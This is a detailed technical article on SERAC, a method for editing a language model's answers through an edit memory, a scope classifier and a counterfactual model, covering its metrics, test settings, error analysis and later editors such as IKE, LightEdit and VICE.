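# SERAC: editing a language model with a memory, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model

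## The model editing problem and SERAC's approach to it

SERAC (Semi-Parametric Editing with a Retrieval-Augmented Counterfactual Model) changes how a trained language model answers chosen inputs without altering the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues introduced it in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022. It belongs to model editing, a line of research that tries to change how a finished model (the base model) behaves on a small set of inputs while leaving the rest of its behaviour as it was.

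### Why edit a trained model

Language models need editing partly because their knowledge goes out of date. T5, BART and GPT-3 still named Theresa May as British prime minister long after Boris Johnson replaced her in 2019. Mitchell and colleagues opened their conference talk with this example, using a GPT-3 answer from November 2021. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) measured the decay on news and scientific abstracts. They trained one model on texts up to September 2017 and another on an equal amount of text that reached into 2018 and 2019, then tested both on articles from those two years. The older model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was up to 16 percent higher, and the gap widened with time. Increasing model size did not solve the problem, since a smaller model trained on recent data could outperform one 60 percent larger that lacked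 it.

Other answers are wrong from the start. *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) gives the example of a question-answering model that named "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. An editor might also suppress outputs that are unwelcome whether or not they are false, such as the toxic text mentioned in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021).

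Retraining on corrected data would deal with all of these, but it takes a great deal of computation, and the model becomes outdated again before the next round. Fine-tuning, which here means brief further training on the correction alone, takes little computation, but it is hard to make it change the right predictions and no others. When De Cao and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of a fact-checking model on one correction at a time, over 99 percent of its other predictions stayed the same, but the correction carried over to only 42 percent of paraphrases. When they fine-tuned every layer of a question-answering model, the correction carried over to nearly all paraphrases, but about a third of the unrelated answers also changed.

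The remaining option is to put the correct fact in the prompt, before the question. Mitchell and colleagues grant that this sometimes works, but cite earlier findings that a model's predictions do not always follow what its prompt contains. This objection has since weakened. In *Editing Large Language Models*, published a year later, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) listed several editors that work by prompting alone, though they also warned that models may not consistently produce text in line with the prompt.

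### The scope of an edit

An edit descriptor is the text that states the desired change. It can be a question followed by its new answer, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson", or a description of behaviour, such as "Topic: jazz. Sentiment: positive". The edit scope is the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. The scope of several edits is the union of their individual scopes.

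For the prime minister edit, the scope clearly includes rephrasings such as "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and excludes unrelated questions such as "Why is the sky blue?". Inputs near the border are harder. "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM" are hard in-scope inputs because the answer to each isn't "Boris Johnson" and the model has to infer it from the edit. "Who is the UK deputy PM?" and "Where did Boris Johnson go to university?" are hard out-of-scope inputs because they share words and subject matter with the edit, but their answers should not change.

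Early tests mostly left out cases near this border. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021) introduced the weight editor MEND in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. They acknowledged that their out-of-scope examples were too easy, and that they had not tested whether an edited model could infer, for example, that Boris Johnson is not a private citizen. Hase and colleagues went further the same year. When they edited the claim that a viper is a vertebrate, they also checked a claim that follows from it (a viper has a brain) and a related one that does not (a viper is venomous).

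How far an edit should reach is often debatable. Mitchell and colleagues train the editor on a dataset of edits, each with sample inputs inside and outside its scope, rather than setting the scope by rule. In practice, whoever builds the dataset decides the scope.

### The case against gradients

The learned editors before SERAC change the base model's weights. They start from the gradient of a single example, which gives how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the probability of the new answer. A second network, trained beforehand on many sample edits, converts that gradient into a weight update. De Cao and colleagues described the gradient as rich in information, as did Mitchell and colleagues in the MEND paper. A year later, the MEND group had changed its view and called gradients "an impoverished signal for model editing".

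A gradient shows which weights matter for the answer to one particular question. It would also show how far the edit should reach if the network used the same weights for every question that depends on the same fact, but networks may not do this. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained networks to perform two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs, and then searched for the weights that each sum needed. The two sets hardly overlapped, so the networks had learned the same operation twice. With the weights for the first sum removed, they still got the second right at least 94 percent of the time. If a language model stores what it needs for "Who is the UK PM?" separately from what it needs for "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", the gradient for the first question gives little information about which weights matter for the second.

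This evidence is only suggestive. The addition networks were small and did not store facts, and although Csordás and colleagues found related behaviour in larger networks, they did not study factual recall. The failures also have another possible explanation. After an edit that made Andrés Manuel López Obrador president of Mexico, a model edited with MEND also named him as vice president. In 2021, Mitchell and colleagues attributed this to the easy out-of-scope examples in the training data, not to the gradient. Both causes may have contributed. The SERAC paper offers the gradient account as a hypothesis, and none of its experiments directly measures how much information about scope a gradient contains.

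"Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale" also raises practical objections to gradient-based editors. Each editor works with only one base model, so a new model needs a new editor, and training one takes more compute as the model grows. Edits also interfere with one another. Hase and colleagues found that the editor of De Cao and colleagues failed almost completely when they applied several edits in a row.

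A weight editor must use a single change to the weights to determine both when the model's answer should differ from before and how. SERAC uses a separate network for each decision. It stores edit descriptors as plain text in a list called the edit memory. For each new input, a scope classifier judges whether the input falls under a stored edit. If it does, a counterfactual model answers using the input and that edit. Otherwise, the unchanged base model answers.

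### Measuring an edit

A good edit must change the right answers and leave the others alone, so it takes two numbers to judge one. Edit success (ES) covers the inputs in scope. For question answering and fact-checking it is the share of them on which the edited model gives exactly the desired answer:

$$\mathrm{ES}(z_e)=\mathbb{E}_{(x_{in},\,y_{in})\sim I(z_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_e(x_{in})=y_{in}\}$$

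Here z_e is the edit descriptor, I(z_e) supplies in-scope inputs with their desired answers, f_e is the edited model, and the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Drawdown (DD) covers the inputs out of scope, which O(z_e) supplies, and counts how often the edited model departs from the base model:

$$\mathrm{DD}(z_e)=\mathbb{E}_{x_{out}\sim O(z_e)}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_e(x_{out})\neq f_{base}(x_{out})\}$$

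A perfect editor has an ES of 1 and a DD of 0. DD compares the edited model's outputs with the base model's rather than with correct answers, so an editor is not penalized for preserving the base model's mistakes outside the scope. The MEND paper defines drawdown as a loss of accuracy or a rise in perplexity, so drawdown figures from the two papers are not comparable.

A chatbot's opinion has no single correct wording, so for dialogue Mitchell and colleagues replace exact matches with likelihoods. They take ready-made positive and negative replies on a topic and compute the probability the edited model assigns to each kind. ES is the product of two factors. The first nears 1 as replies with the desired sentiment become much more probable than replies with the opposite one. The second stays at 1 as long as the edited model gives the desired replies at least as much probability as the base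 model did, and falls towards 0 otherwise, which penalises a model that drifts off topic. If a chatbot has no leaning either way, an editor that changes nothing scores 0.5, not 0. Drawdown becomes a measure of how much the base and edited models' probability distributions over replies on other topics differ, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is still 0 at best, but it can exceed 1.

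Later comparisons mostly use other names for their metrics. Yao and colleagues define reliability as accuracy on the edit itself, generalization as accuracy on its rephrasings, and locality as the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the prediction stays the same. On the same inputs, locality equals 1 minus the exact-match DD. ES has no such direct counterpart because it pools all the in-scope inputs in a test.

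They also add portability, which is accuracy on questions that need the edited fact in another form or in combination with other knowledge. They test it with an alias for the subject, with the relation reversed, and with one further step of reasoning. In their example of a further reasoning step, an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. When asked where he lived as a student, the model should now say Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. The question "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" would count as a reversed relation, so portability overlaps with success on hard in-scope inputs.

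### The four test settings

Mitchell and colleagues took one test from earlier work and built three harder or different ones.

| Setting | Edit descriptor | In scope | Out of scope | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | Who is the Sun Public License named after? Sun Micro Devices | The same question, reworded | What continent is Mount Whillans found on? | T5-large |
| QA-hard | What type of submarine was USS Lawrence (DD-8) classified as? Gearing-class destroyer | True or false: it was a Paulding-class destroyer (false) | The same question about USS Sumner (DD-333) | T5-large |
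| FC | Idaho had 50 confirmed cases and no deaths as of March 23 | Idaho had fewer than 70 coronavirus cases before March 24, 2020 (true) | A claim about a footballer's goals | BERT-base |
| ConvSent | Topic: singing in the shower. Sentiment: positive | What do you think of singing in the shower? | A question about how Game of Thrones ended | BlenderBot-90M |

**QA** reuses the set-up of De Cao and colleagues. The questions come from zsRE, a collection of questions about named entities, and the rephrasings come from back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back. Out-of-scope questions are chosen at random. The base model is a T5-large of 770 million parameters, further trained on Natural Questions, another question-answering dataset. The new answers are runner-up guesses from another model, so they are plausible but often false, like the one about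 the Sun Public License. Hase and colleagues objected to this practice, arguing that tests should turn wrong answers into right ones, which they found to be harder.

**QA-hard** keeps the same edits and base model but adds inputs from inside and outside each edit's scope. One program generates questions that follow logically from the edit, which are usually intelligible but not always grammatical. Another turns a question and its answer into a statement, and the authors add "True or false:" before it. True statements use the edit's own answer, and false ones use a random alternative. The near-miss questions come from a sentence-embedding model, which represents each question as a list of numbers so that similar questions lie close together. The authors rank the other questions by similarity to the edit, skip the nearest 50 because these might be rephrasings, and draw at random from the next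 50. This precaution is sensible, but it also excludes any real near-misses among the first 50, which would have been the hardest.

**FC** asks an editor to bring an outdated fact-checker up to date. It builds on VitaminC, for which Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected over 100,000 factual revisions to Wikipedia. Annotators wrote claims that the sentence before a revision supports and the sentence after it refutes, or the reverse. With additional pairs based on invented revisions, the dataset has more than 400,000 pairs of claim and evidence. In FC the evidence sentence serves as the edit descriptor and the claim as the input. A claim that the evidence supports is in scope with the answer "true", and one that it refutes is in scope with the answer "false". (The SERAC paper's text swaps the codes for "refutes"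 and "neither", but its formula and examples fit only this reading.)

Hard out-of-scope inputs do not have to be generated here, because VitaminC already contains claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. For example, one edit describes how many American football teams from one conference reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, while the claim paired with it covers 1995 to 2017. Easy out-of-scope inputs are random claims from other Wikipedia pages. The base model is a BERT-base fact-checker that De Cao and colleagues trained on claims about Wikipedia as of June 2017, so an edit about the coronavirus pandemic contains information that was not in its training data.

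**ConvSent** tests edits that change a chatbot's attitude to a topic. Each edit describes the desired behaviour instead of supplying an answer. The dataset covers 15,989 topics, of which 15,000 are entities from zsRE and the rest are noun phrases from GPT-3. For each topic, a BlenderBot chatbot with 3 billion parameters wrote ten positive and ten negative opinions. A sentiment classifier then relabelled them, because the chatbot did not reliably produce the requested sentiment. The model being edited is a BlenderBot with 90 million parameters. In-scope prompts insert the edit's topic into hand-written templates such as "What do you think of ...?", and prompts about any other topic are out of scope. ConvSent has no deliberately hard inputs, so it does not specifically test whether an edit about vaccines, for example, also changes what the chatbot says about doctors.

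## The edit memory and the scope classifier

To apply an edit, SERAC appends its descriptor to the edit memory, and nothing more happens until the next input arrives. The scope classifier then compares that input with every stored edit and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the input falls within that edit's scope. Only the highest score counts. If it is at least 0.5, the input goes to the counterfactual model together with the edit that earned the score. Otherwise the input goes to the base model alone. In symbols, the rule that Mitchell and colleagues give is

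$$f_e(x')=\begin{cases} h_\psi(z^{*},x') & \text{if } \beta\ge 0.5\\ f_{base}(x') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$z^{*}=\operatorname{argmax}_{z\in Z}\, g_\phi(z,x'),\qquad \beta=g_\phi(z^{*},x')$$

Here x' is the new input, g_φ is the scope classifier and h_ψ is the counterfactual model. Z is the edit memory, z* is the best-matching edit in it, and β is that edit's score. While the memory is empty, the base model handles every input.

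Suppose the memory holds two edits from Mitchell and colleagues' conference talk: "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" and "Where does Messi play? Paris Saint-Germain". SERAC then receives three questions. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Input | Score against the prime minister edit | Score against the Messi edit | Answered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Messi at Barça? | 0.01 | 0.80 | Counterfactual model, with the Messi edit |
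| Why is the sky blue? | 0.005 | 0.008 | Base model |
| Who is the UK deputy PM? | 0.60 | 0.015 | Counterfactual model, with the prime minister edit |

The classifier routes the first two questions correctly, and in the talk's version the answers are "No" and "Rayleigh scattering". The third is a hard out-of-scope input that the classifier has scored too high, so it goes to the counterfactual model. That model will probably reply "Boris Johnson", and no later step corrects the mistake.

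### Training and the two designs

Mitchell and colleagues train the scope classifier separately from the counterfactual model. Each training edit comes with one input from inside its scope, labelled 1, and one from outside, labelled 0. Training minimises the average binary cross-entropy:

$$\ell(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z_e,\,x_{in},\,x_{out}}\left[\log g_\phi(z_e,x_{in})+\log\bigl(1-g_\phi(z_e,x_{out})\bigr)\right]$$

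The first term penalises low scores for in-scope inputs and the second penalises high scores for out-of-scope ones.

Most of the experiments use an embedding classifier. A small language model called distilBERT turns the edit and the input, each on its own, into a vector of fixed length. The log-probability is minus the squared distance between the two vectors, so with E for the encoder and d for the distance,

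$$g_\phi(z_e,x')=e^{-d^2},\qquad d=\lVert E(z_e)-E(x')\rVert$$

Identical vectors score 1, and the score drops to 0.5 when the squared distance reaches ln 2, about 0.69. An input is therefore classified as within an edit's scope if its vector lies within about 0.83 of the edit's vector. This radius is the same for narrow and broad edits, so the encoder has to learn to place the inputs each edit should cover inside the radius and other inputs outside it.

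The classifier's training loss depends on the distance d between the vectors for the input and the edit. For an in-scope input the penalty is d², so training pulls the input towards the edit. For an out-of-scope input the penalty is −log(1 − e^(−d²)), which rises steeply as the vectors approach each other but is already below 0.02 at a distance of 2. Once random questions lie that far from the edit, they have almost no further effect on training, and only near-misses can make the boundary more precise.

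This design is also fast. In the demonstration code that co-author Charles Lin put online, SERAC can compute each edit's vector once and store it. A new input then needs only one pass through the encoder and one distance calculation per edit.

The alternative is a cross-attention classifier, which processes the edit and the input as one text so that the network can compare individual words. It needs a full pass for every pair of edit and input, so a question takes a thousand passes if the memory holds a thousand edits. Even with ten edits, it helped raise the time per input on FC from 7 to 19 milliseconds. Mitchell and colleagues tested both designs with ten edits, building each on distilBERT and on the larger BERT-base.

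| Classifier | QA-hard ES | QA-hard DD | FC ES | FC DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, distilBERT | 0.921 | 0.029 | 0.792 | 0.247 |
| Embedding, BERT-base | 0.945 | 0.034 | 0.792 | 0.247 |
| Cross-attention, distilBERT | 0.983 | 0.009 | 0.831 | 0.074 |
| Cross-attention, BERT-base | 0.983 | 0.007 | 0.855 | 0.096 |

Cross-attention does better on both tests, and the size of the network matters much less. (The identical FC figures for the two embedding classifiers may be a copying error.) The gap is widest in FC drawdown, where the embedding classifier changes about a quarter of the answers it should leave alone. Mitchell and colleagues suspect that the many numbers in that dataset cause this. Claims of 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths are nearly the same sentence, and a single vector for each may not preserve the difference. They therefore use cross-attention for FC and embeddings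 elsewhere. They mention late fusion as a possible compromise, which processes the two texts separately but compares them in finer detail than one vector each allows.

### Advantages and costs of storing edits as text

Adding ten edits one at a time leaves the same memory as adding them together, and their order does not affect the answers. Mitchell and colleagues note that existing editors do not guarantee this. Removing an edit restores the behaviour that the system would have had without it, because the classifier scores each edit separately and the base model's weights never change. Akyürek, Pan and colleagues (2023) call this kind of reversibility a key advantage of editors that work only on a model's inputs and outputs, although *DUNE*, their benchmark of free-text edits, does not test it.

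The order in which edits are added doesn't affect SERAC's routing, which is a drawback when a fact changes twice. Suppose someone adds "Who is the UK PM? Liz Truss" and leaves the Boris Johnson edit in place. Both entries then match the same questions, and the routing rule doesn't prioritise the newer one. Whoever maintains the memory has to find and remove the old entry.

The memory also grows with each edit. At about 3 KB per edit, a million edits would take up some 3 GB, roughly as much as the T5-large base model, so storage is unlikely to be the first problem. False matches are a more serious one. SERAC acts on the highest score in the whole memory, so every new edit gives an unrelated input another chance to exceed 0.5. If each edit had a one in a thousand chance of wrongly matching a given input, independently of the others, a memory of a thousand edits would produce a false match 63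 percent of the time. Real edits are not independent, and Mitchell and colleagues saw almost no loss of performance with up to 75 edits. But they tried no more than 75, and they tested on plain QA, where the out-of-scope questions are easy.

The SERAC paper suggests limiting the size of the edit memory through periodic self-distillation, which means training a copy of the base model to imitate the complete system and then emptying the memory. The paper does not test this. It would also no longer be possible to delete old edits exactly, because they would be stored in the copy's weights.

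SERAC retrieves only one edit at a time, which limits interference but means it cannot answer questions that depend on two. If one edit names a new prime minister and another names that person's spouse, "Who is married to the UK prime minister?" requires both, but the counterfactual model receives only one. Akyürek and colleagues tried supplying up to 16 edits in the prompt, which did not reliably help. Their version of SERAC stopped improving on arithmetic after four edits and got slightly worse on recent events. But none of their questions required combining edits, so the experiment shows only whether a longer list is more likely to include the right one.

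The last drawback comes from leaving the base model unchanged. Whenever the classifier misses an in-scope input, the user gets the base model's old answer, which the edit should have replaced.

### Which component makes the errors

Since SERAC has separate networks for routing and answering, Mitchell and colleagues could measure the accuracy of each.

| Inputs | Scope classifier | Counterfactual model |
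|---|---|---|
| QA-hard, easy in-scope | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| QA-hard, hard in-scope | 0.855 | 0.987 |
| QA-hard, easy out-of-scope | 0.996 | 0.123 |
| QA-hard, hard out-of-scope | 0.967 | 0.042 |
| FC, all in-scope | 0.909 | 0.875 |
| FC, easy out-of-scope | 0.993 | not measured |
| FC, hard out-of-scope | 0.706 | not measured |

On QA-hard, the classifier is the weak point. It misses 14.5 percent of the hard in-scope inputs, while the counterfactual model gets only 1.3 percent of them wrong. The counterfactual model trains only on in-scope inputs and, as expected, scores very low on out-of-scope ones, so a false match on this test nearly always produces a wrong answer.

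On FC, the errors are less concentrated in one component. Within scope, the counterfactual model errs more often than the classifier (12.5 against 9.1 percent). The classifier still has the highest error rate, wrongly applying an edit to 29.4 percent of the hard out-of-scope claims. That figure is probably a better guide to real near-misses than the 0.967 on QA-hard, because QA-hard's near-miss questions exclude the 50 most similar to each edit.

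### Unfamiliar wording and unfamiliar topics

These accuracies come from test inputs built the same way as the training data. When later researchers tried SERAC on inputs that looked different, the classifier did much worse.

Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, made single edits to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The edits came from CounterFact, a widely used collection that replaces true facts with false ones. On ordinary rephrasings, SERAC gave the new answer 97.9 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for IKE, which puts the edit and some worked examples in the prompt, and 74.7 percent for ROME, which edits the model's weights. Ma and colleagues then had another language model expand each statement into a longer sentence and replaced the answer with a blank, as in "Making its debut on ___, Singled Out burst onto the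 entertainment scene". SERAC's success rate fell to 1.4 percent, compared with 66.7 percent for ROME and 97.8 percent for IKE. The old answer appeared in 28.6 percent of SERAC's outputs.

The scope classifier very likely caused much of the drop, but the figures from Ma and colleagues suggest that it was not the only cause. They blame the classifier and suggest that with a perfect one SERAC could match IKE, which always has the edit in its prompt and so makes no scope decision. However, they did not measure the classifier and the counterfactual model separately. Another editor in the same test, KN, hardly worked, so its outputs should resemble those of an unedited model. It gave the old answer on 47.2 percent of the blanks. If SERAC's classifier had sent every blank to the base model, SERAC should have given the old answer about as often. It did so less often, which suggests that some blanks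 did reach the counterfactual model, which had only 160 million parameters here, and that it failed on them.

Akyürek and colleagues found a similar weakness with unfamiliar topics in 2023. They wrote 200 edits about events of 2022, such as the first successful transplant of a pig's heart into a human patient, and asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions about them. Their version of SERAC kept the scope classifier but used the prompted base model to answer. GPT-4 scored 61.4 percent before editing and 59.6 percent with SERAC. It scored 98.1 percent when the researchers supplied the right edit with each question, so it could use the edits it was given. It scored 95.4 percent with edits retrieved by BM25, a keyword-search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query.

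A score so close to the unedited model's suggests that the classifier rejected almost every question. Supplying wrong edits would probably have lowered the score further, as it did with a retriever based on OpenAI's text embeddings, which always supplied the closest edit and reduced GPT-4's score to 33.3 percent.

Akyürek and colleagues guess that mismatched training data were responsible, since the classifier had been trained on events from 2021. Their results on arithmetic fit this explanation. In that test the edits are equations such as 54 × 76 = 4104 and the questions are word problems, and the researchers mention no mismatch with the training data. SERAC raised the score of the open model Flan-T5-XXL from 8.6 to 43.9 percent, while BM25 reached only 13.5 percent. A trained classifier can evidently find matches that a comparison of shared words misses, provided it has seen similar ones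 in training.

BM25 did well on recent events, but it also generally lowered accuracy on questions that no edit should have affected. In Akyürek and colleagues' setup, it supplies an edit with every question, relevant or not. Later editors try to avoid both faults by separating two steps that SERAC handles with a single score, choosing an edit and deciding whether to use it. *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing* (2025) blames retrieval without a relevance filter for damage to unrelated answers, and adds a binary classifier that checks each retrieved edit. The trained selector in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) does much the same, as does the scope check in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026), which extends the approach to questions about images.

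### Whether benchmarks can reward a good classifier

A scope classifier that can decline is useful only if some inputs require declining. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, argues that the usual benchmarks contain no such inputs. Singh built INLAY, an editor with an external memory. INLAY can recite the stored answer, reason over the retrieved text, or decline and let the base model answer. Singh tried all three actions on 1,689 questions from CounterFact and two other datasets. Declining succeeded on only 19 questions, and another action also succeeded on each of them. A hypothetical router that always chose the best action scored 0.7874, the same as a fixed rule that never declined.

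The reason is that the correct answer to every question was the one after the edit, so the base model's own answer was wrong by design. To confirm this, Singh removed the relevant edit from memory for half of the questions. Declining was then the only right action for 52 of them, and the perfect router beat the fixed rule by 0.042.

Singh concludes that current benchmarks cannot measure scope decisions, and applies this to every editor descended from SERAC. The experiment is convincing for the questions it used, but the conclusion is too broad. Singh did not run SERAC. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on QA-hard and FC, which both contain out-of-scope inputs, and the 0.706 on FC measures how well the classifier declines such inputs. CounterFact also includes neighbourhood prompts, which concern similar subjects and whose answers an edit should not change. The 1,689 questions did not include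 these prompts, but Singh's appendix reports that, with GPT-J as the base model, INLAY scored 0.826 on them and WISE, another editor that routes its inputs, scored 0.999. Singh also acknowledges that the RippleEdits benchmark contains some questions of this kind.

*When to Write and When to Suppress* (Zhang and Huang, 2026) compared several routers, which match an input to a stored edit, and found large differences on out-of-scope prompts. It did not test SERAC's classifier. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, a small network trained on word features correctly declined to apply an edit 98.5 percent of the time, and a router based on sentence embeddings only 49 percent. On zsRE, the embedding router correctly declined 90 percent of the time. A rule that applied an edit whenever its subject appeared in the question never declined correctly there, because the out-of-scope questions often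 concern the same subject. Requiring the relation to match as well raised its rate to 91 percent.

Researchers can therefore use existing benchmarks to distinguish good routers from bad ones, but only if they score inputs that an edit should not affect. Singh's criticism does hold for any comparison that reports only accuracy on edited facts, because that measure does not penalize a classifier for accepting unrelated inputs.

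## The counterfactual model

When an input is in scope, SERAC joins the text of the retrieved edit to the input and passes both to the counterfactual model. The output has the same form as the base model's, which is a short answer in question answering, a true-or-false label in fact-checking and a reply in dialogue. Given "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson" followed by "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", the counterfactual model should produce "False".

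### Training

Mitchell and colleagues train the counterfactual model by minimising

$$\ell(\psi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{z_e,\,(x_{in},\,y_{in})}\,\log p_\psi(y_{in}\mid z_e,x_{in})$$

Each training example consists of an edit z_e, an in-scope input x_in and the desired answer y_in. The loss falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability p_ψ when it receives the edit and the input together.

The counterfactual model is never trained on out-of-scope inputs. Earlier systems that answer from retrieved text sometimes fail to use it, and Mitchell and colleagues avoid this by training only with edits that are known to help. If the training included irrelevant edits, the model would also have to learn when not to use an edit, which the scope classifier already decides.

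What the counterfactual model learns depends on the in-scope examples. In plain QA, these are all rephrasings of the edited question, so copying the answer from the edit is always correct. One of the paper's baselines compares the base model's internal representation of a new question with those of the edited questions, and returns the stored answer word for word if one is close enough. Its ES on QA is 0.944, not far below SERAC's 0.986. On QA-hard, where many answers have to be inferred from the edit, its ES drops to 0.515, while SERAC's is 0.913. A trained counterfactual model therefore matters most for hard in-scope inputs.

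For QA and QA-hard, the counterfactual model is T5-small, which has about 60 million parameters, less than a tenth as many as T5-large, the model being edited. In the other two tests, the counterfactual model is the same size as the model being edited. Both are BERT-base in the fact-checking test and BlenderBot-90M in the chatbot test.

Mitchell and colleagues use unlikelihood training for dialogue, because training on the desired reply alone could make the opposite reply more probable too. "I like bananas", for example, shares most of its words with "I don't like bananas". With this addition to the loss, training raises both the log-probability of replies with the right sentiment and log(1 − p) for replies with the wrong one, where p is the probability of the unwanted reply. The log(1 − p) term is close to 0 when p is small and falls steeply as p approaches 1, so the most probable unwanted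 replies are penalised most.

### The prompted base model as an alternative

SERAC wouldn't need a separate counterfactual model if the base model could use the edit itself. Mitchell and colleagues tested whether it could by keeping SERAC's memory and classifier but putting the retrieved edit in the base model's prompt.

| Setting | ES, prompted base model | ES, SERAC | DD, prompted base model | DD, SERAC |
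|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA | 0.487 | 0.986 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| QA-hard | 0.278 | 0.913 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| FC | 0.627 | 0.877 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| ConvSent | 0.506 | 0.991 | 0 | 0 |

Both versions retrieve the same edits, so the gap in ES comes from the model that answers. On ConvSent, the prompted chatbot scores about the same as an editor that changes nothing would. The prompted fact-checker has the lower drawdown on FC, probably because edits have little effect on its answers, so receiving the wrong one does little harm.

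The result supports training a model to use edits, but it doesn't show that this model must be separate from the base model. The T5-large base model had been trained to answer questions, and the fact-checker to judge claims, without an accompanying passage. The counterfactual models had been trained to use a passage placed before the input.

A later editor called LTE instead trains the base model to follow edits, but this can damage the model's other abilities. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, LTE lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, from 0.518 to 0.046, and its score on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, from 0.681 to 0.617.

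### Later editors that prompt the base model

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests written in ordinary language, has since made prompting far more effective. Akyürek and colleagues tested Flan-T5-Large, an instruction-tuned model about the same size as SERAC's T5-large. Putting the right edit in its prompt raised its accuracy on questions about recent events from 37.9 to 98.4 percent. The questions were multiple-choice, so the figure is not comparable with ES on QA. Their version of SERAC prompts the base model because the models they tested were already instruction-tuned and outsiders could not train some of them.

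Prompting did not work for every kind of edit. With the right equation in the prompt, Flan-T5-Large solved only 56.2 percent of the arithmetic word problems. The smaller Flan-T5-Base gave stereotyped answers more often when the edit warned against the stereotype. On one set of questions, the rate rose from 39.4 to 74.4 percent.

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li et al., 2023) went further with IKE, which has neither a counterfactual model nor a scope classifier. Its prompt contains the new fact and up to 32 worked examples about other facts. "Copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply one to a rephrased prompt, and "retain" examples show a prompt whose answer should stay the same. The base model must infer from these examples whether the edit applies.

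The examples mainly help the model leave other facts unchanged. Zheng and colleagues measured how often a model still preferred the true answer on CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts. Without an edit, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J did so 83.2 percent of the time. Adding only the new fact cut this to 37.9 percent, and adding the examples too raised it to 77.0 percent. For OPT-175B, a model almost thirty times larger, the figures were 86.9, 32.3 and 85.1 percent, so greater size alone did not stop the model from applying an edit too widely.

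Most memory-based editors now involve no additional training, though *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) names SERAC as an exception. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues work on IKE's approach, using the same three kinds of example.

A small trained model can still compete with a much larger prompted one. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared SERAC with IKE on edits from 25 fields of knowledge. SERAC used OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters, as its counterfactual model for every base model. The table gives generalization scores, which here cover aliases, reversed relations and multi-step questions as well as rephrasings.

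| Base model | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) | 78.79 | 76.46 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 81.32 | 79.05 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 83.66 | 89.52 |

IKE outperforms SERAC only with Llama 3.1, and even then SERAC is more reliable on the edit itself (98.96 against 93.54). The generalization scores are lenient for both, because a word counts as correct if it is among the model's five most likely predictions.

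*Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* introduced LightEdit in April 2026. LightEdit keeps SERAC's memory but prompts the base model with whichever of the five closest edits its selector accepts. It also makes the first token of the old answer less probable, because a model may repeat what it learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it. With Llama 3.1 8B as the base model and 1,000 edits from zsRE, this step raised reliability from 0.898 to 0.954.

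Even the lower figure is well above the 0.487 that the prompted T5-large scored on questions from the same source, although the two tests differ in other ways. The Llama model was the plain pretrained version, so instruction tuning cannot fully explain the improvement.

On UniEdit, LightEdit averages 91.65 with Llama 3.1, against 88.96 for SERAC. The difference comes almost entirely from locality, where LightEdit scores 92.36 and SERAC 84.25. Generalization is nearly equal, at 83.27 for LightEdit and 83.66 for SERAC. (The LightEdit paper prints 85.66 for SERAC, which does not fit its reported average.) The gain therefore seems to come from better selection of edits, not from using a larger model to answer.

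LightEdit had the harder task, because SERAC was trained on UniEdit and LightEdit's selector was not. When Chen and colleagues limited SERAC's training to one field at a time, its generalization fell markedly.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (October 2026) introduced VICE, which applies the same idea to questions about images. Each memory entry holds the edit, its image, a written summary of the image and a set of worked examples. If the scope check accepts an entry, VICE adds the entry's text to the prompt of the unchanged base model. After 1,000 edits to the model LLaVA-v1.5 on one benchmark, VICE gave the new answer essentially every time and SERAC 85.57 percent of the time. The SERAC figure comes from an earlier paper.

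The gap was much wider on unrelated questions about images, where VICE left about 98 percent of answers unchanged and SERAC only 15.69 percent. The VICE paper attributes SERAC's low score to its text-based retrieval, so the score is not evidence against the counterfactual model. Without its worked examples, VICE's reliability fell from 1.00 to 0.32, even though the prompt template still includes the new fact.

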